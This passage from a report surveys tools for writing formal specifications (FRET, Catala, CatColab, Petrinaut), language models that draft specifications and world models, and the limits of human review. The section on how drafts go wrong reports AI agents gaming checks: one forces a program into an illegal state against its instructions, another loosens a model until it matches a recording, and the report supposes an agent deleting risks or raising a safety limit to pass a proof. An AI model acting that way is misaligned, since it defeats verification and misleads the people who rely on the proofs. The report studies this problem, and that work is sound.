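The method also requires a number for how much each group would gain, which people often can't give. Ammann wants methods that still work when such information is partial or uncertain. If the shift workers' gain from W could be between 2 and 3.5, W's product is between 24.5 and 42.9, and W might no longer be the best choice.

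## Tools for experts who are not formal-methods specialists

An endocrinologist can decide how soon the pump's alarm should sound after the sensor fails, but she probably can't write that rule as a temporal-logic formula or spot a mistake in one. Several groups have built tools for experts like her. Depending on the tool, the expert writes restricted English, works through a legal text with a programmer, or draws a diagram, and the software translates the result into a form that a verifier or an ordinary computer can use.

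### Structured English: FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is open-source software for writing requirements in a restricted form of English. A requirement has up to six fields, of which three are mandatory: the component, the word "shall" and the response.

| Field | What the expert enters | Example for the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the run in which the requirement applies | In automatic mode |
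| Condition | What triggers it | if sensor_silent |
| Component | What has to act | the controller |
| Shall | A fixed word | shall |
| Timing | When the response is due | within 15 minutes |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy alarm_on |

FRET translates the written requirement into temporal logic and shows its meaning in ordinary English and in a timeline diagram. The user can also set the variables step by step in a simulator and see whether the requirement holds.

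In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues used FRET on ten problems that the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin had published to test verification tools. Each problem comes with requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, diagram software for designing control systems. One requirement concerns roll hold, an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft banked at a set angle. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the mode is engaged, the autopilot must aim for 30 degrees in the same direction.

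The team needed three attempts to write this. The table shows when each version would make the autopilot set its target to 30 degrees on two imaginary flights.

| Version | Enters roll hold at 35° and stays there | Enters at 20°, then a gust pushes it to 35° |
|---|---|---|
| If the angle is over 30° and roll hold is on, *immediately* set the target | On entry | When the angle passes 30° |
| *Always* have the target set while the angle is over 30° and roll hold is on | At every step | At every step above 30° |
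| *In roll hold mode*, *immediately* set the target if the angle is over 30° | On entry | Never |

Only the third version matches the original on both flights. The simulator helped the team see the problem with the first one, because it showed that FRET treats a condition as a trigger, which counts only at the step when it becomes true. With shortened names, the formula for the third version is

H ( roll_hold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬roll_hold) ⇒ ( |angle| > 30 ⇒ target = 30 · sign(angle) ) )

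H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step of the run. The part before the first arrow identifies the moment of entry, when roll hold is on and either the run has just begun or roll hold was off one step earlier. The formula printed in the paper has "not first" instead of "first", which would apply the rule at nearly every step of roll hold. The team's software generated code with the correct condition. Few pilots would notice the difference in the formula, but they would easily see it in the simulator.

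A verifier then compared the requirement with the Simulink model and found a counterexample. The aircraft entered roll hold at −90 degrees, so the target should have been −30, but the model set it to 0, the angle one step earlier. The team wrote a fourth version, in which the target equals the previous angle, and the verifier proved that the model satisfied it. This version omits the 30-degree limit, so an aircraft banked at 80 degrees one step earlier would get a target of 80. Mavridou and colleagues concluded that the model was probably incomplete or wrong. Editing a requirement until the proof succeeds may therefore make the requirement match a design error instead of exposing it.

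Of the 74 requirements, the team wrote 69 in FRET and analysed 64. The verifier proved 23, found counterexamples to another 23, and reached no answer on the remaining 18, which included all four requirements for a small neural network. Writing the requirements went much better than proving them. Of the five requirements the team did not write in FRET, one needed a condition that lasts for ten seconds, which FRET could not yet express. Another was trivial, one fell outside the model, and two were so unclear that even the team's domain expert couldn't interpret them.

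Some counterexamples exposed conflicts between requirements. One rule sent an autopilot to standby when the pilot was in control, and another sent it to normal operation when the system was supported and its sensor data were good. When all these conditions hold at once, no design can obey both rules. The team added "and the pilot is not in control" to the second rule, which gives the pilot priority. This is a sensible choice, but someone who knows flying needs to approve a decision about who controls an aircraft.

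The team used seven of the 112 combinations of scope, condition and timing that FRET offered. Three-quarters of the requirements had the simplest form, "the component shall always satisfy…". An expert may therefore need to learn only a small part of the language.

### Statutes as code: Catala

Catala is a programming language for laws that amount to a calculation, such as those on taxes and benefits. Lawyers helped to choose its keywords, as Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko describe in *Catala* (2021). The programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the code for it underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two.

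Catala keeps the usual order of a statute, with the general rule first and the exceptions later. Behind the keywords, each definition has the form

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c ⟩

where the e's are exceptions, j is a condition and c is the value in the general case. The program works out the result as follows:

- If exactly one exception gives a value, that value is the result.
- If two or more exceptions give a value, the program stops with an error.
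- If no exception gives a value and j is true, the result is c.
- If no exception gives a value and j is false, there is no result.

For example, section 121 of the US tax code lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from selling their home if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet further conditions, one of which is that both have lived there long enough. The cap for a joint return is then

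cap = ⟨ ⟨ | couple qualifies :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

Suppose a couple gains $400,000. If they qualify, the exception gives $500,000 and they owe no tax on the sale. If one of them moved in only last year, the exception gives no value, the cap is $250,000, and $150,000 is taxable. (A further paragraph adds up what each spouse could have excluded if unmarried, which comes to the same amount here.)

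The error in the second rule is useful when a law changes. If legislators added a $300,000 cap for homes in disaster areas and didn't mention couples, two exceptions would apply to a qualifying couple in a disaster area, so the program would stop and report where both are. In many other languages, the programmer would have written a chain of "if" statements, and the program would have applied the first exception that matched without anyone asking a lawyer which was correct.

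Writing the code also forces people to settle details that the text leaves open. The statute says "2 years", and the team had to look up a regulation to learn that this means 730 days. They also had to state that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. Adding months to a date is harder, since one month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala's compiler that checks whether the result of a calculation depends on how the program rounds such dates.

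When the lawyer and the programmer try a test case, Catala can show which paragraph of the statute produced each step of the result. Choosing the cases is a weak point, because lawyers in French agencies write them by hand and budgets limit how many they write. *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to Catala programs, searching for inputs that make a program follow different paths.

The finished program can run directly or be translated into a conventional programming language. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that the core steps of this translation preserve the program's meaning. A verifier could use such a program as a specification by requiring an agency's software to give the same answer for every household. The method suits laws that leave little to judgement, and Merigoux and colleagues restrict it to those.

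Merigoux and colleagues mention that nearly a million Americans received a wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax authority had implemented the rules incorrectly. To test Catala on a real system, they used it to write out the calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code as well as executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text, and writing it uncovered a bug in the official implementation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes the bug to fine distinctions in the law that became visible only when somebody formalised it. The bug shows that the method can find errors in software that an agency has already released, though not how often official calculations are wrong.

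French administration has tried Catala but doesn't appear to depend on it yet. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits agency and one with the tax authority, and says wider benefits could come eventually. Inria's *package catala* documentation still calls it a research project.

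### Diagrams: CatColab and Petrinaut

Much of what a scientist or a supply-chain planner knows is easier to draw than to write, unlike statutes and requirements, which are already sentences. CatColab is a web-based editor in which several people can build a model together. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, announced it in 2024 and described it as an early alpha in *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025).

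A user opens a notebook and chooses a "logic", meaning a small modelling language for one kind of subject, such as database structures or biochemical networks. One of the examples that the Topos Institute shows is the standard SIR model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). The user enters two processes. In infection, one susceptible and one infected person become two infected people, and in recovery, an infected person becomes a recovered one. If each process runs at a rate proportional to the product of its inputs, the equations follow:

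dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The software plots how the three groups change over time, so an epidemiologist can spot some mistakes without reading the equations. For example, if she forgets to make the susceptible person an input to infection, the first term of the second equation becomes βI. The curve for infected people then rises past the size of the population whenever β is larger than γ.

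CatColab can also search a diagram for feedback loops, which the institute demonstrates on a model of a cap-and-trade system for emissions. Simulation and loop searches are good ways to explore a model, but neither bounds the probability of harm. CatColab represents models with category theory, an abstract theory of structures and the relations between them, and the mathematics is still changing. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) argues that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, don't usefully fit the existing approach, and proposes another for them.

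Petrinaut, HASH's editor for Petri nets, produces models closer to those that ARIA's programme needs. In the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a site for the programme's working documents, HASH builds an example in stages. A supplier delivers liquid nitrogen to a customer's tank, which holds 42 units out of a possible 54. The user draws places for things like "liquid in the tank" and "tanker at the depot", and transitions for events such as a delivery. Liquid leaves the tank when the customer uses it and when it boils off.

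Suppose the supplier sends a refill each time the customer has used 8 units. The software can list every state the net can reach, and one of them is a deadlock, in which the tank is empty, the customer has used fewer than 8 units since the last order, and nothing more can happen. This is extremely unlikely with a steady customer. But if the factory closes for a two-week holiday, the liquid nitrogen keeps boiling off while nobody uses any. At the rate HASH gives in a later version, 0.16 units an hour, the tank is empty after about 11 days. When the staff return, they have no gas to use, so they never trigger an order.

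Petrinaut can extend a basic net with transitions that take a random time, tokens that carry data such as the type of gas in a tanker, and data that changes continuously, with or without random noise. A net with all these features is called a *stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net*. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed this kind of net at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions.

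Adding time lets a planner estimate how often a tank runs dry. In HASH's second version, one tanker serves two customers. If the tanker has just left for the customer with the longer journey when the other places an order, the other may wait 9 hours for that delivery, 4 for the tanker's return and 6 for its own delivery. That totals 19 hours, but its remaining 16 units last only about 17. These journey times are averages. The model draws each actual time from an exponential distribution, which gives a journey that averages 6 hours an 8% chance of taking less than half an hour. HASH acknowledges that this is a problem and uses a more realistic distribution in the full model.

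Each addition to the basic net makes proof harder. The deadlock check works because the basic net has a finite number of states. Once tokens carry continuous quantities such as pressure, the software can't list every state, and HASH calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem. HASH relies instead on simulation, with methods that make rare events easier to estimate. Experts can therefore draw more realistic models in Petrinaut than the tool can currently prove safe.

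HASH's published examples show that the editor can represent a gas supplier, a fleet of trucks and a chip factory, and that its analysis finds logical mistakes. The examples are illustrative, and HASH reports no comparison with data from a real company. The claims that the method suits "virtually any cyber-physical domain" and that HASH's platform helps organisations build "hyper-accurate" knowledge graphs both come from the maker, the second from Vilkinsons.

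The work on chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains is at a similar stage. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes a partnership with computer scientists at Oxford. One of the tasks HASH lists in its public report for ARIA is creating synthetic supply-chain data. Synthetic data are useful for developing software when companies won't share their records, but can't show that a model matches a real supply chain. Pickering's *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (2025) reports early findings from HASH's interviews with practitioners. The interviews were about how the industry uses AI and didn't test whether the practitioners could use Petrinaut.

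The safety rules for these supply chains also need work beyond the diagram. In another post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, Vilkinsons suggests that a controller should never deliver a batch that has failed a quality check and never choose an action that increases the risk of a shipment getting too warm. The first rule is easy to check in a Petri net by treating delivery of a failed batch as a forbidden state. The second needs a baseline to measure the increase against. If a truck breaks down in the heat, every available action may leave the vaccine at more risk than it was an hour earlier, and the rule would forbid them all.

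### Can experts write alone?

The best evidence comes from Catala, and it favours pairing lawyers with programmers. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect lawyers to write the code alone, because they think maintainable software needs a programmer. They interviewed lawyers and programmers at a French agency where the lawyers write a detailed description of the rules and the programmers turn it into code. The descriptions were often ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers clarifying them. Working together at the same screen replaces those calls.

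Lawyers who don't write the code can still review it. Merigoux and colleagues ran a small test of this with 18 law students who had never programmed. After a 45-minute introduction, the students read the code for the first paragraph of section 121 and filled in a questionnaire, then answered it again after 15 minutes of asking questions. In the second round, seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. The researchers had deliberately reversed an inequality sign in the code, and only two of the seven found the error.

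Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after such a short course. It is also a safety warning, because the other five students were willing to certify a program with a serious error. For example, a reversed sign in the two-year test would give the tax exemption to people who hadn't lived in the house long enough. Seven people are too few to estimate a detection rate (the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 71%). The students were French and didn't know American tax law, so lawyers reviewing a law they work with might do better.

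The evidence on FRET is less direct. Mavridou's team had a control engineer as domain expert, a requirements specialist and a verification specialist. The engineer and the requirements specialist wrote the requirements together, and even they didn't always find it straightforward to translate the English into FRET's language. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, including Mavridou, later used FRET on a concept for a new aircraft, but they too work at NASA or its contractor KBR. Neither team consisted of newcomers using the tool without its makers.

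Few figures exist on how long this work takes. Merigoux and colleagues spent four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers formalising section 121 of the US tax code in Catala, and covered about 15% of it, or 350 lines including the legal text. At that pace, the 1,500 lines for French family benefits would take about 34 hours of joint work. Merigoux and colleagues infer that a small team could formalise the whole US tax code in a few years, but part of one section is weak evidence for that. The eight hours also exclude training the programmer, who in this case had helped to invent the language.

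Evidence on why organisations abandon such tools is mostly anecdotal. The French army's pay system has to handle 174 bonuses and supplements. According to Merigoux and colleagues, three attempts to modernise it failed because the contractors' work was completely disconnected from the military statutes, and the system had to be scrapped. The French income tax system has the opposite problem, since its tool stayed in use long after it was out of date. The tax authority wrote its rules in a custom language from 1990, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* attributes the increasing difficulty of maintaining them to the language's shortcomings and its compiler's technical limits. Ageing code and a loss of competence also keep the system from using modern compiler techniques. Catala partly guards against this by producing code in conventional languages, which an agency could keep running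 if Inria stopped supporting the compiler. The agency would still need someone who could change the rules when the law changed.

The public evidence for CatColab and Petrinaut consists mainly of demonstrations by their developers. A useful study would give the same written requirements to domain experts working alone and to experts paired with a formal-methods specialist, plant some errors, and record the hours each group spent and the errors that remained. It should also bring the participants back after six months to revise their models, since experts who can use a tool only straight after a course won't be able to keep a safety proof up to date with it.

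## Language models as drafters of models and specifications

Experts work slowly when they need a specialist's help to write formal text, and there are few specialists. *Autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of ordinary text into a formal language, could take over much of the writing. Most systems for it now use language models. An endocrinologist would describe a rule in her own words and spend her time reviewing the translation.

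In the usual process, a language model reads documents or interviews the expert, then writes a draft. A checker, such as a parser or a verifier, returns error messages, and the language model repairs and resubmits the draft until the checker finds no more errors. The expert then reviews the draft.

### Parsing, consistency and meaning

Suppose the endocrinologist says that the alarm must sound within 15 minutes after the sensor stops sending readings. The language model's first draft of the formal rule lacks a closing bracket, so the parser reports an error and the model fixes it.

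The next draft parses, but the language model has also used the pump's manual to draft a rule that forbids alarms at night. If the sensor fails at 3 a.m., no controller can obey both this rule and the one that requires an alarm. A verifier can find this inconsistency, but a clinician has to decide which rule takes priority.

With the night rule gone, the draft is

G ( sensor_silent ⇒ F≤15 alarm_on )

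The formula parses and is consistent, but the 15 counts steps, as does the 24 in the insulin limit. With five-minute steps, the alarm may take 75 minutes. Parsers and consistency checks won't detect this, so someone has to compare the formula with what the endocrinologist meant.

Published scores often differ widely between these levels. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds syntax constraints and retrieved examples to small language models that translate requirements into temporal logic. The full system raised the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that parsed from 10.0% to 92.8%, but raised the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

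### Requirements into logic

Larger models show the same gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on requirements that came with a list of names to use in the formulas. Given five worked examples, GPT-4o produced formulas that parsed 78.2% of the time and had the right meaning 14.7% of the time. It mainly failed by using names that weren't on the list. Some of these names may be easy to correct, such as "alarm" in place of "alarm_on", but others refer to things that aren't in the requirement's setting.

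Testing whether a formula has the right meaning takes a lot of work because somebody has to supply the correct answer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares six language models on 15 requirements that researchers had first formalised by hand. With so few requirements, one formula changes a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested language models on a larger scale, using 581 problems from programming contests. They asked the models to specify which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They then ran each specification on test cases, including ones that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

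With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because much of what they wrote didn't compile.

If the test had included only the valid cases, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid one. A verifier that used one of these specifications could certify a faulty program. Contest problems are also unusually easy to specify because their writers try to state every condition, which clinical instructions rarely do.

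### Models of real software

Software provides the strongest evidence on machine-written world models, because researchers can compare a model of a program with the program itself. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of eleven systems and asked them to write models of those systems in TLA+, a specification language for systems in which many things happen at once. The benchmark measures whether each TLA+ model parses and how much of it runs. It also checks the model's meaning, by testing whether it allows what the real program did in recorded runs and whether it satisfies known properties of the system.

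One of the eleven is etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent. In 2025, researchers gave language models only the code and the task of modeling it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all failed to write a formal model that parsed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one that did, but it matched only 7.69% of the program's recorded actions.

The same group later reran the benchmark with newer models. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, nearly all of them now wrote valid syntax, but the leading ones averaged about 46% on matching recorded runs and 41% on known properties. Scores varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 reaching 81% on properties.

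These scores came from language models without an agent's tools. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, tested Claude Code, an agent that can explore a code base and run programs. They also tested their own system, Specula, which puts such agents through a longer loop of checks and repairs. The table gives average scores on five systems.

| System and language model | Parses | Runs | Matches recorded runs | Satisfies known properties |
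|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| The same, with standard TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

Standard tools barely helped, because Opus 4.8 could already use the language well. Feedback about how the real program behaves helped far more. The loop also needs a capable model, since Haiku 4.5 often marked unfinished work as complete.

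The people who built the benchmark also built Specula, so the perfect scores deserve some caution. The 249 bugs Specula found in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new, are better evidence. Its makers reported 89, and the systems' developers have so far confirmed 68. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and $57, whereas models the group had earlier written by hand took months.

It's less clear how much of this carries over to medicine. A program's code is always there to consult, and Specula can insert a delay into a running program to check whether a suspected fault is real, but nobody can run that kind of test on a patient.

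### Planning domains and worlds written as code

Planning software needs a list of possible actions, with each action's conditions and effects. For the pump, "give a correcting dose" might require a recent sensor reading and raise the active insulin. Researchers usually write such lists in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They rate seven of their survey's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, so later studies could well produce different figures. Text2World, a 2025 benchmark with hundreds of planning domains, found that models trained to reason did best, but even the best of them had limited ability.

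A language model can also write the world model as an ordinary program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. PoE-World, another system from 2025, combines many small programs of this kind, each covering one regularity, and weights them by how well they fit observations. It uses the combined model to plan moves in the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a language model turns a world's rules, written in plain English, into a program. One example world is a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, in which a quarter of the debt, rounded down, turns into new bugs. The framework accepts the program only if it has the right inputs, runs in isolation, and doesn't break any of the invariants declared by the world's author. A second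 language model can also criticise the program before it is accepted.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that runs on a laptop, write programs for three such worlds. In all 24 test runs of 20 steps, the programs matched a hand-written reference exactly. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, it got none of the 24 runs right, because errors accumulate from step to step.

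Schwoebel and colleagues give a 95% interval of 86% to 100% for the programs' success rate. But the 24 runs tested only three programs, one per world, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 24 separately written programs would be.

The result with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model matters more for safety, because the checks accepted every program it wrote although none got every branch of the rules right. Schwoebel and colleagues say that "verified" here means only that the program respects its declared invariants and passes its test cases, not that its rules are correct. For the patient, the invariants might be that glucose is never negative and that active insulin never rises without a dose, and a program that ignores exercise can satisfy both.

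### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells companies a version of the drafting loop as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for AI applications. The checks, generally available since August 2025, compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave.

The policy's owner uploads the document. A language model extracts variables, each with a description in ordinary English, and writes logical rules that connect them. Suppose a pump supplier's policy is "We replace a faulty pump free of charge if it is less than four years old and you have registered it." The draft might be

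faulty ∧ age < 48 ∧ registered ⇒ free_replacement

with the age in months.

Next, the owner tests the rules. The service can generate scenarios that the rules allow, and the owner judges whether each should be possible. The owner can also write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect. Suppose the owner enters a registered pump that failed after five years, with the answer "You have to pay", and expects the verdict "valid". The service instead returns "satisfiable", which means the answer fits the rules but doesn't follow from them, because the draft covers only pumps under four years old and leaves open whether older ones are free too. The owner can fix this by changing "if" to "if and only if".

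Once the policy is in use, language models translate each customer's question and the chatbot's answer into the policy's variables, and a logic solver checks the answer against the rules. If the chatbot tells a customer with a faulty three-year-old pump that the replacement is free, the verdict is again "satisfiable", because nobody has established that the customer registered the pump. The service makes several translations, and if they disagree too much, it reports an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

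Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes the same two-stage design and reports a more specific result, a soundness above 99%. The system very rarely declares an answer valid when it isn't. Soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the system recognises, so a checker that never declared anything valid would be perfectly sound.

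A figure of this kind also doesn't show whether a company's own rules match its own document. If the supplier's owner had skipped the test with the five-year-old pump, the solver would still have reasoned correctly, but from an incomplete rule. Both figures come from Amazon. A useful outside test would use documents Amazon hadn't chosen, have their owners review the rules, and count the errors left in the rules as well as the wrong verdicts.

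### How drafts go wrong

Language models tend to fill gaps in the source with common patterns. In ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, the servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server votes again, the code replaces its old vote. Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper kept both votes, so it counted votes that no longer existed. SIGOPS traces this error to a pattern common in formal-methods textbooks.

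The source itself is often ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically produce the first without a clarifying question. In the same way, a language model that formalises "if glucose remains high" will supply a threshold that is common in the medical literature. The clinician who reviews the formula sees a familiar number that isn't marked as a guess.

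Specula reduces this problem by requiring evidence for every property, such as a line of code, a comment or a bug report. Textbook Raft requires a majority of servers to have an entry in permanent storage before any server reports it as committed. MongoDB, a database based on Raft, can be set to report an entry as committed while it is only in memory. Specula found this change in the project's history and wrote a weaker property to match. A drafter of clinical rules could likewise attach the source sentence to each number and ask the expert about any number without one.

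Drafts can also contain constraints that aren't in the source. When Claude Code worked without Specula on libspdm, a library for secure communication between devices, it assumed that the software had already verified a certificate at a point where the protocol doesn't guarantee this. The verifier then reported a violation that wasn't a bug. An invented constraint in a specification usually causes false alarms or an overcautious controller, but one in a world model can make the verifier miss a danger. If the drafter adds the assumption that patients always eat within half an hour of a mealtime dose, the verifier won't check what happens when a patient takes the dose and falls asleep before dinner.

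The repair step creates a different problem, because the easiest change that passes a check may make the model less accurate. While modelling the Raft code in Kudu, another database, an agent had to make its model reproduce a recorded run. The agent let a server in the model overwrite the end of its log in every case, although the real code does so only when entries conflict. The model then matched the recording, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete an entry that the servers had already committed.

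Specula caught this because it also checks each repaired model against known properties of the protocol. A model that allows too much breaks one of these properties, and a model that rules out something that really happens fails the other check by rejecting a recording.

For a safety proof, ruling out too much is the more dangerous error. Suppose the insulin controller fails the 1% limit because of patients who cycle. An agent told to get the proof through could delete exercise from the world model or raise the limit to 2%. Recordings would expose the deletion only if some recorded patients had exercised, and they can't expose the change to the limit at all. The agent should therefore not be allowed to edit the limit. People can be tempted to make such changes too, as the aircraft engineers showed when they edited an autopilot requirement until the verifier accepted it.

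Stronger models may cheat less. When Specula ran on Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the step where it tries to reproduce each bug in the real program. In 33 cases the agent failed to reproduce the bug and withdrew the claim. In the other six it broke its instructions by forcing the running program into an illegal state to make the bug appear. Opus 4.8 never did this under the same instructions, but Cheng and colleagues expect hallucination and this kind of cheating to persist in future models.

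A second language model can review the draft, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but were wrong, it accepted 49, or about 26%. If it also accepted all of its roughly 336 correct specifications, about one in eight of the accepted specifications would be wrong. Using a model from another company might help, although it will have been trained on many of the same textbooks.

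Human review isn't reliable either. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### Will better models solve this?

ARIA expected general AI models to gain many of the abilities its programme needed "by default", and the software results since then fit that expectation. In 2025, most leading language models couldn't write a valid model of etcd's Raft code. By July 2026, an agent running Opus 4.8 wrote models of five systems, some of comparable complexity, that scored 70% on average for matching recorded runs of those systems. Adding a loop of checks raised the average to 100%. AI companies have since released stronger language models.

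Some of the remaining errors also look like gaps in skill that training could close. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. In those cases, it could evidently work out what the problem required but failed to express it in logic.

Dalrymple expects ARIA's tools to speed this up. ARIA plans to release them openly so that AI companies can train models on them. He points out that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a correct proof earns the same reward whether its specification is right or wrong, so this training should make models much better at finding proofs than at choosing what to prove.

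Lahiri takes the opposite view, that the main bottleneck is validating specifications, since only the user can say whether one is correct. The request to remove duplicates supports his view because its wording fits both readings, so even a better drafter would have to guess or ask. His argument is strongest for facts and preferences that nobody has written down, and much weaker where the answer is in the documents and the drafter overlooked it.

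The benchmarks mostly measure the second situation. Their tasks come with source code or a complete problem statement, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model can draw out knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Stronger models should still reduce the work left for experts. A model trained on the diabetes literature may well generate a question about exercise before the endocrinologist mentions it. But more training on public text will not reveal that the children at one clinic switch off their alarms during lessons, or whether their parents would accept a 1% risk.

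## Checking that the formal text says what the experts meant

One way to check a formal rule is to show it to the expert, with an English translation if she can't read formulas, and ask whether it is right. People have mostly done poorly when researchers tested them on this kind of review.

### How well people read specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people using a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how blue could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

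Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that left blue a way to lose. In a safety review, accepting a flawed specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

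Some cases showed the raw formula, some an English version and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that had claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and found that none had tested this on anyone.

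In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to raise the score by making people work through examples. They gave 55 participants a simpler game, in which one robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to a red player. One group only judged the specifications. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

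Average accuracy was 65%, excluding eight people who gave up. The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%. These scores didn't differ significantly, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. The 2023 and 2024 scores aren't comparable because the second study offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to illustrate.

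People make fewer mistakes translating short formulas into English than translating English into formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who had already used linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until" but no clock times. In the second survey round, students got 23% of the translations into English wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. For translations from English into logic, the error rates were 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers.

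The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". For the pump, this would turn the alarm rule into

sensor_silent ⇒ F≤15 alarm_on

Without the G in front, the rule covers only the moment the pump starts, so the sensor could fail an hour later without any alarm. When reading formulas, about half of the students in that round misunderstood "until" (U). The formula "suspended U new_reading" requires a new reading to arrive eventually, but these students thought it could hold even if none ever came. Greenman and colleagues seem to have made a mistake with this operator too. They describe "G(Red) U (not Red)" as impossible to satisfy, but it holds if the red light is off at the start.

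Programmers have similar trouble with assertions, which are short logical checks on a program's output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers some functions with assertions that a language model had written. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

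Suppose reviewers with these scores check 100 rules, of which 20 are wrong. They accept about 59 of the 80 correct rules and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted rules are wrong, compared with 20% before the review, and the reviewers have rejected about 21 correct rules.

Even plain-English comments that matched the assertion exactly produced no significant gain over having no comment. Comments that left out part of the assertion were worse than exact ones, and made people more confident than they were with no comment. This is a problem for any tool that shows a clinician a plain-English summary instead of the formula.

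There is some contrary evidence. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, an interface that lets people use temporal logic to ask about a simulated car's behaviour. It reports that participants with no training in logic were good at both reading and writing the queries, though some ignored the constraints or confused "behind" with "in front of". However, a safety review requires judging every behaviour a specification allows, which is probably harder than describing one behaviour to look for.

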